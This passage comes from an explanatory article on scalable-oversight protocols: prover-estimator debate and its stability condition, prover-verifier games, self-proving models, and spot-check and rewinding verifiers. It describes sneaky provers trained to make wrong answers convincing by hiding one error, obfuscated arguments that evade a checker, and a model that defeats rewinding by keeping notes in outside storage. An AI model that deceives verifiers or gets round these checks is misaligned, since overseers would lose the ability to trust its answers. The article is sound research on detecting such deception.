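|P[*T* accepts a real outcome] − P[*T* accepts a drawn outcome]| ≤ δ.

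Suppose half the patients will survive, but no efficient method can tell which half. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes all efficient tests, even though each patient's outcome is already settled.

Dwork and colleagues proved that a small program can pass such tests no matter how complicated the truth is. If the board's tests are circuits of size *s*, and the board sees the program's probability for each patient in the sample, the program can be a circuit of size O(*s*/δ²). Their bound is much larger if the board can also ask how the program would rate other patients. In a debate, Alice sees only Bob's estimates for the claims in front of her, so the smaller bound applies.

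Bob has to rate several subclaims at once, and his tests are small programs that may query Alice. The proof constructs his distribution as follows:

1. Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false the same probability.
2. The procedure looks for a test whose average result on the right answers differs by at least δ from its average result on draws from Bob's distribution.
3. If there is one, the procedure shifts Bob's probabilities a little in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjusts them so that they still add up to 1.
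4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no such test is left.

For example, suppose Alice's guesses about a kind of subclaim are right 90% of the time. Answers drawn from Bob's first distribution match her guesses only half the time, so a test for agreement can distinguish them from the true answers. The correction shifts Bob's probabilities towards Alice's guesses. By the end, his probabilities reflect everything about the subclaims that such tests can extract from Alice.

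This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting guesses in response to a series of objections, even when each one is the worst possible for the current guess. The average error is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Every step here starts from an error of at least δ, so the procedure must stop within a number of steps proportional to 2^*q*/δ². Bob's final circuit only has to repeat the corrections, each of which takes a limited number of queries to Alice, so the circuit stays small even if the right answers are very hard to compute.

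Each of Alice's bets is a test of this kind. In any round, her bet compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with a draw from his new distribution. Replacing the draw with the right answer changes her expected gain by less than δ, because his new distribution is indistinguishable from the truth. Her expected gain from comparing his earlier estimate with the right answer is also less than δ, because the earlier distribution was indistinguishable from the truth too. She therefore gains less than 2δ per round on average, and choosing δ small enough keeps the total below η.

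The remaining score is for her first answer. A draw from Bob's first estimate matches that answer about as often as the right answer does, so her expected score for it is about P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρ^(*d*+1), the main term in the theorem.

### The proof does not supply a Bob

Nobody could run this procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's distribution with the right answers, which can take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and limits his size, but it gives no way to train him. In the comments, the researcher Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that the existence of small circuits might be too weak a result to matter in practice. The evidence from training is discouraging so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol, and the models did not reach the honest outcome.

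Even the limit on size is large, because Bob has to list a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of subclaims. There are 16 combinations for four subclaims and 4,096 for twelve. The factor 2^(3*q*) in the theorem is then 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so *q* is assumed to be a small fixed number. In the drug example, Alice would do better to group the twelve studies into a few subclaims, provided the grouped argument stayed stable.

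The factor 1/η² also makes the formula's result large, because η has to be small compared with the score for an honest answer. For the sixteen-leaf tree with ρ = 4 and η equal to 1% of 1/64, the formula, ignoring constants, allows Bob up to about 2.7 trillion gates for each bit of the question, while checking every leaf would take sixteen verdicts. Any saving has to come from much deeper trees in which ρ is much smaller than *q*. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the researchers leave open how small Bob's circuit could be.

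### Why Alice has to commit first

Soundness means that Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. One version of Alice might know the factors of a particular 617-digit number, while another knows which chemical reactions are slow. A Bob built against the first would query her about factors, and his estimates about chemistry might be poor. If he had to commit to a strategy before Alice chose hers, she could look for subjects on which his estimates are wrong and bet on those.

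The second theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first and Bob replies. The theorem allows each debater to fall short of the best achievable score by up to α. Suppose that:

- α is less than ε/ρ^(*d*+1);
- Bob's circuits are large enough for η to equal ε/ρ^(*d*+1);
- provability and stability each hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions.

Then in every such equilibrium,

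P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] > 1 − 5ε.

The proof compares two scores. If Alice is wrong on a fraction *w* of questions, Bob can limit her score to at most (1 − *w*)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. If she switched to the honest strategy, she would score at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob replied. In equilibrium she could not gain much by switching, so *w* must be small. The honest strategy's occasional failures contribute 2ε to the bound on *w*, η contributes ε, and the debaters' imperfect play contributes less than 2ε.

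These conditions become demanding as the tree gets deeper. With ρ = 4, two splits and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that Alice is more than 95% correct if provability and stability each fail on at most one question in 6,400. With ten splits, each may fail on at most about one in 419 million.

Because of the order of play, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he is close to his best reply. They would also train Alice to propose and defend solutions, and Bob to look for flaws and rate the evidence. To get Bob's probabilities, a developer could sample several answers from him and count them, or use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false".

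A developer could then check Alice's average score to see whether training had worked. If she can't support her answers with stable subclaims that she can answer, a well-trained Bob should keep her score below a known threshold. But a high score is reassuring only if Bob is close to his best reply, since Alice can score well by lying to a weak Bob.

### What one debate reveals

The score from a single debate is weak evidence of whether Alice's answer is right. Suppose the answer to half of 1,000 questions is yes, and neither debater can tell which half. Bob says 50% every time, and Alice guesses. On each question, her expected score for the first answer is half of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whether or not her guess is right. Over all 1,000, she is right about half the time and scores about half of what she would if she were always right, so her total fairly reflects her accuracy.

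Bob's estimates have the same limitation, because they only have to be indistinguishable from the truth on average over questions drawn from μ. He may be badly wrong about some questions, as long as Alice cannot tell which ones. The equilibrium theorem therefore limits how often Alice is wrong but does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. It also does not cover questions from a different distribution, where Alice might notice errors that Bob has not learned to avoid.

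The researchers believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but in October 2026 several of them published a protocol for the same class of problems with a guarantee for every question. As Li and colleagues describe it, Alice answers each subclaim and loses at once if her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of those answers. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. He doesn't have to estimate whether her answers are right or know anything about her strategy.

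Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect such an equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than one in which Bob has to keep adapting to Alice. As with the random checks of published papers, the drawback is that Bob usually misses the lie in any one debate. His guaranteed chance of catching it is only 1/ρ^*d*.

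## The stability condition and what it excludes

Both protocols work well only when ρ is small. In prover-estimator debate an honest Alice scores 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and in the newer protocol Bob may catch a lie only once in ρ^*d* debates. With ten levels, ρ^*d* is about a million if ρ is 4 and about 62 billion if ρ is 12. The usefulness of either protocol therefore depends on which arguments have a small ρ.

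### What ρ measures

Suppose Alice splits a claim into *q* subclaims, and a rule *M* turns their answers into an answer to the claim. Let *z*\* be the list of right answers, and let *z* be a random draw from Bob's joint distribution. The split is ρ-stable if, for every distribution Bob might give,

P[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρ × max*ᵢ* P[*zᵢ* ≠ *zᵢ*\*].

The left side is Bob's error about the claim, and the right side is ρ times his largest error about any one subclaim. Bob may correlate his errors however he likes. For example, he can say there is a 10% chance that all of Alice's evidence is wrong at once, which makes him 10 percentage points off on every subclaim and on the claim. So ρ is at least 1 unless no set of answers could change the conclusion.

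An honest Alice needs stability because Bob can otherwise hide a large lie in many small ones. Suppose her claim is true and requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by betting that he will contradict himself. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low.

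If Alice splits the claim once and the judge sets ρ to 4, her first answer is worth up to 0.0625 and the last bet is worth up to 1. By lying, Bob avoids a loss of 0.0625 but takes a loss of 0.01, so he is better off lying. If the judge sets ρ to 100, lying lets him avoid a loss of only 0.0001, and he still loses 0.01. Bob is then better off telling the truth, but an honest Alice receives only 0.0001.

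Soundness doesn't need stability because it concerns a dishonest Alice, and Bob only has to give probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth. The rule *M* is one more calculation inside her tests, and the proof is the same whether *M* is robust or fragile. If Alice had hidden one false subclaim among the 100, Bob would give the same estimates, but they would now be accurate. With ρ set to 4, he can therefore defend the same estimates with little computation against both an honest but fragile argument and an obfuscated one. The judge in the physics debates could not tell these two kinds of argument apart either.

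### The mistake in the 2025 preprint

Under the 2025 rules, Alice bet on Bob's conditional estimate for the subclaim she picked, which could depend on the answers the judge had already drawn for earlier subclaims. This was a mistake, which Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen corrected, and the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses marginal probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its total probability of being true, over all possible answers to the other subclaims.

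The argument with sixteen leaves shows why this matters. Alice has four subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Suppose the judge draws "true" for the first three. Bob's conditional estimate for the fourth is then zero, because one of the four must be false. But the judge drew from Bob's distribution, which gives no evidence about the real subclaims, so the fourth still has a 3/4 chance of being true. Alice picks it, says that zero is too low, and gains 3/4 of the bet on average if Bob's next estimates are accurate.

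If the judge draws "false" earlier, Bob's conditional estimate for every later subclaim is 100%, and Alice gains 1/4 of the bet by saying this is too high. Each of the four draws is equally likely, so she gains 3/8 of the bet on average, using an argument she knows is wrong. If Bob gives marginal probabilities instead, his estimate is 3/4 for every subclaim whatever the judge draws, and Alice gains nothing.

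The correction changed the theorem as well as the rules:

| | 2025 preprint | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimate for a subclaim | Depends on the answers drawn so far | Its marginal probability |
| Stability | Errors must shrink at each level (ρ below 1) | Errors may grow by a factor of ρ (at least 1) |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed score | (1 − ε)/*n* | 1/ρ^(*d*+1) |
| Bob's circuit | O(*q* × 2^(2*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²) | O(*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²) |

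The preprint covered arguments with *nᶜ* steps for a question of length *n*. If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 3, the argument has a billion steps, and under the preprint's theorem an honest Alice with a stable argument would still have scored about 1/1,000. Under the corrected theorem, her score depends on the ρ of her argument.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability by saying that if Bob is 90% confident in each subclaim, he should be perhaps 95% confident in the main claim. Suppose the main claim holds if at least three of five subclaims do. If each subclaim is independently 90% likely to be true, the main claim is about 99% likely. But if only the marginal probabilities are fixed at 90%, Bob can make the failures coincide. He can say there is a one in six chance that exactly three subclaims are false, with every set of three equally likely, and that otherwise all five are true.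 Each subclaim is then false 10% of the time, and the main claim is only 83% likely. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1, so no argument that could fail meets the 2025 description.

### The same number in query complexity

The smallest ρ for which a split is stable already had a name in query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Li and colleagues identify it as fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block *B* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight *w_B* of zero or more, so that for any one subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

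ρ = max Σ*_B* *w_B*, where Σ*_B∋i* *w_B* ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

To see why the two numbers are equal, suppose Bob's distribution is off by at most ε on each subclaim. Let the weight of *B* be the probability that he is wrong on exactly the subclaims in *B*, divided by ε. These weights obey the limit, so their total is at most the fractional block sensitivity, and Bob's error about the claim is ε times their total. Conversely, dividing the best possible weights by their total gives a distribution in which Bob is always wrong about the claim but off by at most 1/ρ on each subclaim.

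By linear programming duality, ρ is also the smallest possible sum of weights *tᵢ* on the subclaims, if the weights in every sensitive block must total at least 1. In the newer protocol, Bob uses the weights that reach this minimum and picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's answer to the claim is wrong, her wrong answers to the subclaims form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

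### Worked values

When the subclaims supporting a conclusion all count equally, ρ is the number of subclaims divided by the smallest number that would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

| Rule | Right answers | Fewest errors that change the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All *q* subclaims hold | All *q* hold | 1 | *q* |
| Most subclaims hold | Two-thirds hold | A quarter of those that hold | 4 |
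| Most of five hold | All five hold | 3 | 5/3 |
| Both halves of a computation are correct | Both are correct | 1 | 2 |

In the two-thirds case, one-sixth of all the subclaims have to be wrong for support to fall to one half. One-sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so ρ = 4. With five subclaims, ρ rises from 5/3 to 2 if only four of them hold and to 3 if only three do, because a closer vote is easier to overturn. These are also the average numbers of random checks Bob needed in the published papers example.

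The value of 2 for halving compounds at every level. A computation of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* halvings, so an honest Alice scores 1/2^(log₂ *T* + 1), or 1/(2*T*). For a million steps, this is about one in two million. Halving is therefore no better than having the judge check one random step, which would find a single error one time in a million. Splitting more widely doesn't help either. If Alice divides the million steps into 1,000 parts and each part into single steps, there are only two levels, but ρ is 1,000 and ρ² is a million again.

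### The size of Bob

The extra score η that a dishonest Alice may gain has to be of order 1/ρ^(*d*+1) or smaller. Putting η = 1/ρ^(*d*+1) into the bound on Bob's circuit gives

O(*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² × ρ^(2*d*+2)).

The full argument has *qᵈ* leaves. Each further level multiplies the number of leaves by *q* and Bob's bound by slightly more than ρ². So for deep trees the bound is smaller than the full argument only if ρ² is less than *q*. Halving fails this test because ρ² is 4 and *q* is 2. A two-thirds majority passes only with more than 16 subclaims, and 2^(3*q*) is then at least 2⁵¹, about two quadrillion. A unanimous majority of five passes because (5/3)² is about 2.8, which is less than 5.

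The table compares three kinds of ten-level argument. The figures for Bob's circuit come from an upper bound, with constants left out, so a much smaller circuit may exist.

| Each split | Leaves in the full argument | Bound on Bob's gates, per bit of the question | ρ^*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, both needed | 1,024 | 54 billion | 1,024 |
| Majority of five, all hold | 9.8 million | 1.2 trillion | 165 |
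| Majority of twelve, eight hold | 62 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 million |

Even for the unanimous majority of five, the bound falls below the number of leaves only when the full argument is 35 levels deep and has about 3 × 10²⁴ leaves. For smaller arguments, the theorem doesn't guarantee that prover-estimator debate needs less computation than checking every leaf. This compares the debaters' work, not the person's, because doubly-efficient debate also needs only one human verdict when people's answers are fixed.

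The last column shows the average number of debates needed to catch a lie in the protocol of Li and colleagues, if Bob's chance is only the guaranteed minimum. Catching a lie with near certainty takes O(ρ^*d* log *n*) debates. The protocol can therefore save work whenever ρ is noticeably below *q*, even if ρ² is not. For the majority of five, it takes 165 debates on average, compared with 9.8 million leaves. It saves nothing for halving, where ρ and *q* are both 2.

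### Pooled evidence and long chains

Arguments that pool many pieces of evidence can be stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. It also gives the example of a programmer who supplies many tests. A reviewer may doubt any one test, but the tests together can still make it likely that the code works.

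Long chains of reasoning are unstable because every step has to hold. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust such an argument when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. If people judge each step correctly 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they judge all 100 steps of an argument correctly only 37% of the time. This reason for distrust is less convincing for a mathematical proof, where a careful reader can be nearly certain of each step.

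For mathematical subclaims, the corrected paper suggests that the debaters supply proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. A long proof then counts as one subclaim, which a computer checks in full, so the number of steps no longer affects ρ. This has become more practical in 2026 because AI systems can now write formal proofs millions of lines long, like the one Aaronson described. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim under debate, and Lean cannot check a long legal or scientific argument that nobody can formalize.

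Many arguments combine the two structures. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a debater who first elaborates the question and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the elaboration is wrong, the argument fails however good the evidence is. Suppose the answer is right if Alice has interpreted the question correctly and most of five findings support her. If all five do, they contribute 5/3 to ρ and the interpretation adds 1, so ρ is 8/3. Bob should pick the interpretation with probability 3/8 and each finding with probability 1/8. One fragile step like the interpretation is tolerable, but a hundred would add 100 to ρ.

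According to UK AISI, the theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, knows about such fragile steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The institute expects accidental mistakes at these steps to do less harm than deliberate ones. If researchers could make this precise, an argument might need less stability when the debaters make mistakes only by accident.

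The 2025 preprint also proposed making fragile arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of independent evidence, following von Neumann's method of building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, the vote does not help with a chain. Suppose a chain has 100 steps that all have to hold, with five pieces of evidence for each. Bob can say that one of the steps is false and that most of its evidence is misleading. ρ is then 100 × 5/3, or about 167, which is worse than the 100 for the steps alone.

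Independence still matters for a different reason. If most published papers rely on the same faulty dataset, a majority of them can support a false conclusion. Stability doesn't exclude this, because it measures how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether the rule for combining them is right. The preprint warned that neither the protocol nor questions to the human oracle can establish independence. UK AISI lists independence as a separate open problem and notes that people's biases tend to be the same across judges and over time.

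### Barnes's objection

The preprint's title presented the protocol as a way to avoid obfuscated arguments. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes called the title "a bit misleading" and described two kinds of hope that remain. Barnes thought the result should not much change anyone's views.

The obfuscated arguments problem may be rare in practice. Debaters may find it hard to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, and Barnes considered it plausible that the 2020 recipe for building them fails under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Alternatively, honest debaters may usually have an argument that is both short and stable. The honest side in the physics debates might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of a system that learns to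 translate without supervision. Such a system may know what a sentence means without having any compact argument for its translation.

The other hope is for a protocol that can detect when the debaters could locate any error in an argument. Mathematicians' concepts let them judge quickly whether a lemma in a proof about primality testing is correct, but they have no such way to judge whether a 617-digit number has a factor in a certain range. A protocol that distinguished these cases could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate handles badly. It would still exclude any correct answer that a system can reach but cannot support with an argument people understand.

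Irving agreed and added that later experiments on supervision methods had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped to run more debates with people and to build datasets that test for the problem. As already acknowledged in the post, the paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

Jacob Pfau, another commenter, disagreed with Barnes and argued that most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it affects only completeness, so the result should change their views considerably. Barnes replied that the original post had always described the problem as how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. On this reading, a protocol that is safe but gives fragile honest arguments little or no reward does not solve the main difficulty. The corrected theorem supports that reading for long chains, because an honest Alice's score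 falls to the level of random checking.

A reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, and Barnes answered that the 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate yields evidence of who is lying. The corrected definition reflects this better because it admits fragile arguments with a penalty. A single split into three subclaims that must all hold has a ρ of only 3.

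Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to measure how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

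### Whether a better protocol could do without stability

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can overcome a large ρ. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and Bob and the judge can together ask the human oracle *m* questions about the leaves of Alice's argument. Then there is some set of leaves that would reverse the conclusion if they were false, and that Bob and the judge have at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of checking. Unless they check there, they cannot distinguish a sound argument from one in which those leaves are false. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* questions, which is about 840,000 for a million-step computation split by halving.

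The proof counts Bob's own questions as well as the judge's. But a trained Bob might already know where an argument is weak, or the leaves might follow a pattern that lets him settle many of them at once. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for the size of Bob in prover-estimator debate. UK AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors for depth, number of subclaims, stability or accuracy, or show that they are necessary. A different definition of stability might avoid the factor that is exponential in *q*. UK AISI also suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness. Alice would count as honest if no small circuit that can query her model could tell her correct arguments from her incorrect ones much better than chance. It is unknown whether this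 weaker aim would need less stability.

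## Protocols with a single prover

In every protocol so far, Bob must find Alice's errors or at least estimate how likely they are. A developer who doubts that a second model would do this reliably could instead train one model, Alice, to convince a verifier that her answer is right.

A protocol with a single prover is an interactive proof, in which a randomised verifier questions one untrusted prover. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, uses the term "argument system" for a weaker version whose soundness has to hold only against provers limited to polynomial time.

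A simple case is Freivalds' test for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose Alice multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports *C* as the product. Repeating her work by the schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and rejects if they differ. This takes about three million steps. If one of the million entries in *C* is wrong, the results differ whenever *r* has a 1 in that entry's column, which happens half the time. If the verifier runs ten tests, each with a new random list, all ten miss the error once in 1,024 times.

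The verifier never has to search for the error, so Alice gains nothing by hiding it, and an obfuscated argument cannot pass a test like this. But the test works only because the verifier knows the rule that connects *A*, *B* and *C*. No such rule is known for human judgement, and without Bob, nobody tells the verifier which judgement to check. In the debate about a contract with a million pairs of clauses, Bob could expose a single conflict by asking a person one question, while a verifier checking pairs at random would need about a million questions on average.

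Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that no single-prover protocol can work for every oracle computation, even if it only has to stop cheaters with limited computing power. Researchers have therefore either trained the verifier to judge ordinary arguments or restricted the computations that Alice has to prove.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In these games, Alice, the prover, sends a single message, and a verifier that is also learning decides what to conclude from it. They showed that the rules of the game determine whether its equilibria are desirable, and tested the idea on toy problems.

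Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school maths problems. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and an answer key supplied the labels.
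2. The prover received problems along with a randomly chosen role. In the helpful role, training rewarded solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it rewarded solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.
3. The new prover's solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, and both models started again from their original weights.

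An idealised version of this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and no prover can get an incorrect one accepted. They assumed that the provers can use any deterministic strategy, and training neural networks may not find the equilibrium.

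The reward that worked best gave the prover a fixed penalty for any solution the verifier scored below average, whether or not the solution fitted the role. Another version gave priority to fitting the role, and solutions written in the two roles soon differed in style. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One, about how many glasses of lemonade a seller has left, includes speculation about pressure from the seller's relatives. A later one calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Every step is sensible except the division, which gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the cost is for four gallons instead of three.

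The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers for up to 8,000 steps to attack them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, though some fooled the smaller verifier until round 4. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

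### The effect on people and the cost in accuracy

The researchers also tested whether people could follow the solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

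For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover never matched its accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practised or more tired.

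These solutions are too short to show what would happen with an obfuscated argument, in which no step looks worse than the others. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating stayed very low. The sneaky prover had learned to confine its error to one place, where a careful reader could still find it.

The verifier might still learn to reject obfuscated arguments, because the answer key shows that the conclusion is wrong even if nobody can find the false step. But if long honest arguments look the same, the verifier would have to reject those too. On questions without an answer key, the method doesn't guarantee that an obfuscated argument would fail. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on known answers throughout and expect the method to be less useful where such answers are too hard to collect.

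The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues used the same text to solve the problem and explain it, and suggested separating the two. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by training a solver only for correctness, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. A translator can help only if a checkable version exists, which was the difficulty with the physicist's intuition in the OpenAI debates.

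### Verifiers fixed in advance

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train only the prover. Their self-proving models give an answer and then prove it to a verifier written by hand. For example, a model can prove that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7 by giving the equation 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 7 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 91 and 35 also divides 7, so none can be larger.

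Chen and colleagues explain that self-proving models have the usual soundness guarantee against any prover, but completeness only on average over the questions the model is likely to face. A model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers, but it can almost never prove a wrong one. An obfuscated argument would fail because the verifier accepts only proofs in a system already known to be sound. However, someone must already have such a system for the question, and nobody has one for deciding whether to interview a job applicant.

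In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn too. They describe a general game with any number of provers and verifiers, in which the designer chooses who can message whom and in what order. The single-message game of Anil and colleagues is one case, and a debate between two competing provers is another. The designer aims to choose rules whose equilibria are valid proof systems.

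They also require that any prover could solve the problem if it gave the verdict itself. At an equilibrium that is a valid proof system, the verifier rejects obfuscated arguments along with all other false ones. But if training stops short of that equilibrium, the verifier may accept them, as in the game of Kirchner and colleagues.

### Spot checks on human judgement

Chen and colleagues return to computations that consult people, and consider those whose result doesn't depend on a few answers. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such computations uses cryptography:

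1. Alice runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the verifier a short code, computed from the whole record, that commits her to every entry.
3. She gives a cryptographic proof that a record matching this code leads to the output she claims.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them and shows that they match the code, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

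If the prover's output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers in her record must be wrong. Suppose there are a million questions for people and ε is 1%. If the verifier asks people 200 of them, it has about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer. If it asks 1,000, the chance falls to about one in 23,000.

The protocol does not protect the verifier if the computation is fragile. If the output depends on all million answers and Alice changes one, the 200 spot checks would find the change only 0.02% of the time. Instability in prover-estimator debate weakens only the guarantee for an honest Alice. Here the honest prover always succeeds, but a dishonest one can also succeed if the computation is not robust. The verifier therefore has to know that the computation is robust before trusting the result.

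Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can reverse means little. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes, but it does not protect a conclusion that depends on every judgement being correct, because Alice can choose where to lie. The majority votes proposed in the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate have the same limitation.

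The verifier must also have a description of the computation. Alice therefore can't choose her own subclaims, as she did with the coins in the obfuscated argument that seven is even. But this condition also rules out tasks that people don't know how to do, and Chen and colleagues leave those as an open problem.

A different protocol works for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial. It needs no robustness and only one question to the oracle. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a random point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, changing even one answer gives a polynomial that disagrees with the true one almost everywhere, so the verifier can easily catch a single error. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but people can't answer the made-up questions that correspond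 to random points.

### Rewinding the prover

The first protocol uses cryptography to stop Alice from changing her record once she knows which entries the verifier will check. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the model's state instead. Alice computes her full record in an error-correcting code but doesn't send it. To read each bit, the verifier restores her to the moment just after she finished the record and asks for that bit. She cannot know what else the verifier has asked, so she does no better than if she had fixed the record in advance.

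This resembles questioning saved copies of a debater, but no opponent chooses the questions. It also needs no unproved assumptions about cryptography. Guan and colleagues are unsure whether it is prudent to rely on such assumptions while AI is bringing them under more scrutiny, and they point to recent AI work on the exponential time hypothesis.

In the table, *n* and *m* are the lengths of the input and output, ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle, and *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps. The questions fall into *d* levels, and the questions in each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. The bounds omit constants, logarithmic factors and terms for the required level of security.

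| Computation | Protects against | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level of questions | Any prover | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| Robust, *d* levels | Any prover | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *d*/ε |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial-time provers | *n* | 1 |
| Robust, with rewinding | Any prover the verifier can rewind | *n* + *m* + 1/ε, after reading the computation once | 1/ε |

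Guan and colleagues tested rewinding on computations that put between 256 and about 67 million questions to an image classifier, which guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier took an eighth of the time of running the computation directly, but it saved no time on computations with fewer than about seven million questions.

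This small number of questions is enough only if the computation is very robust. About 30% of the answers must be wrong for 76 random checks to have a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing a lie. If only 1% were wrong, the verifier would need about 2,750 checks to achieve this.

As in Chen and colleagues' protocol, an obfuscated lie about a computation would fail if the computation is robust but could pass if it is fragile. Rewinding adds another weakness, because the protocol is not sound if Alice can use storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that can save notes to an outside file, for example, could keep track of earlier questions and adjust its answers.

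### When the person checking makes mistakes

These protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead make a person the verifier and allow that person to carry out some checks wrongly. In each round, the person asks the model for a detail and checks it. Two error rates determine how much a passed check is worth:

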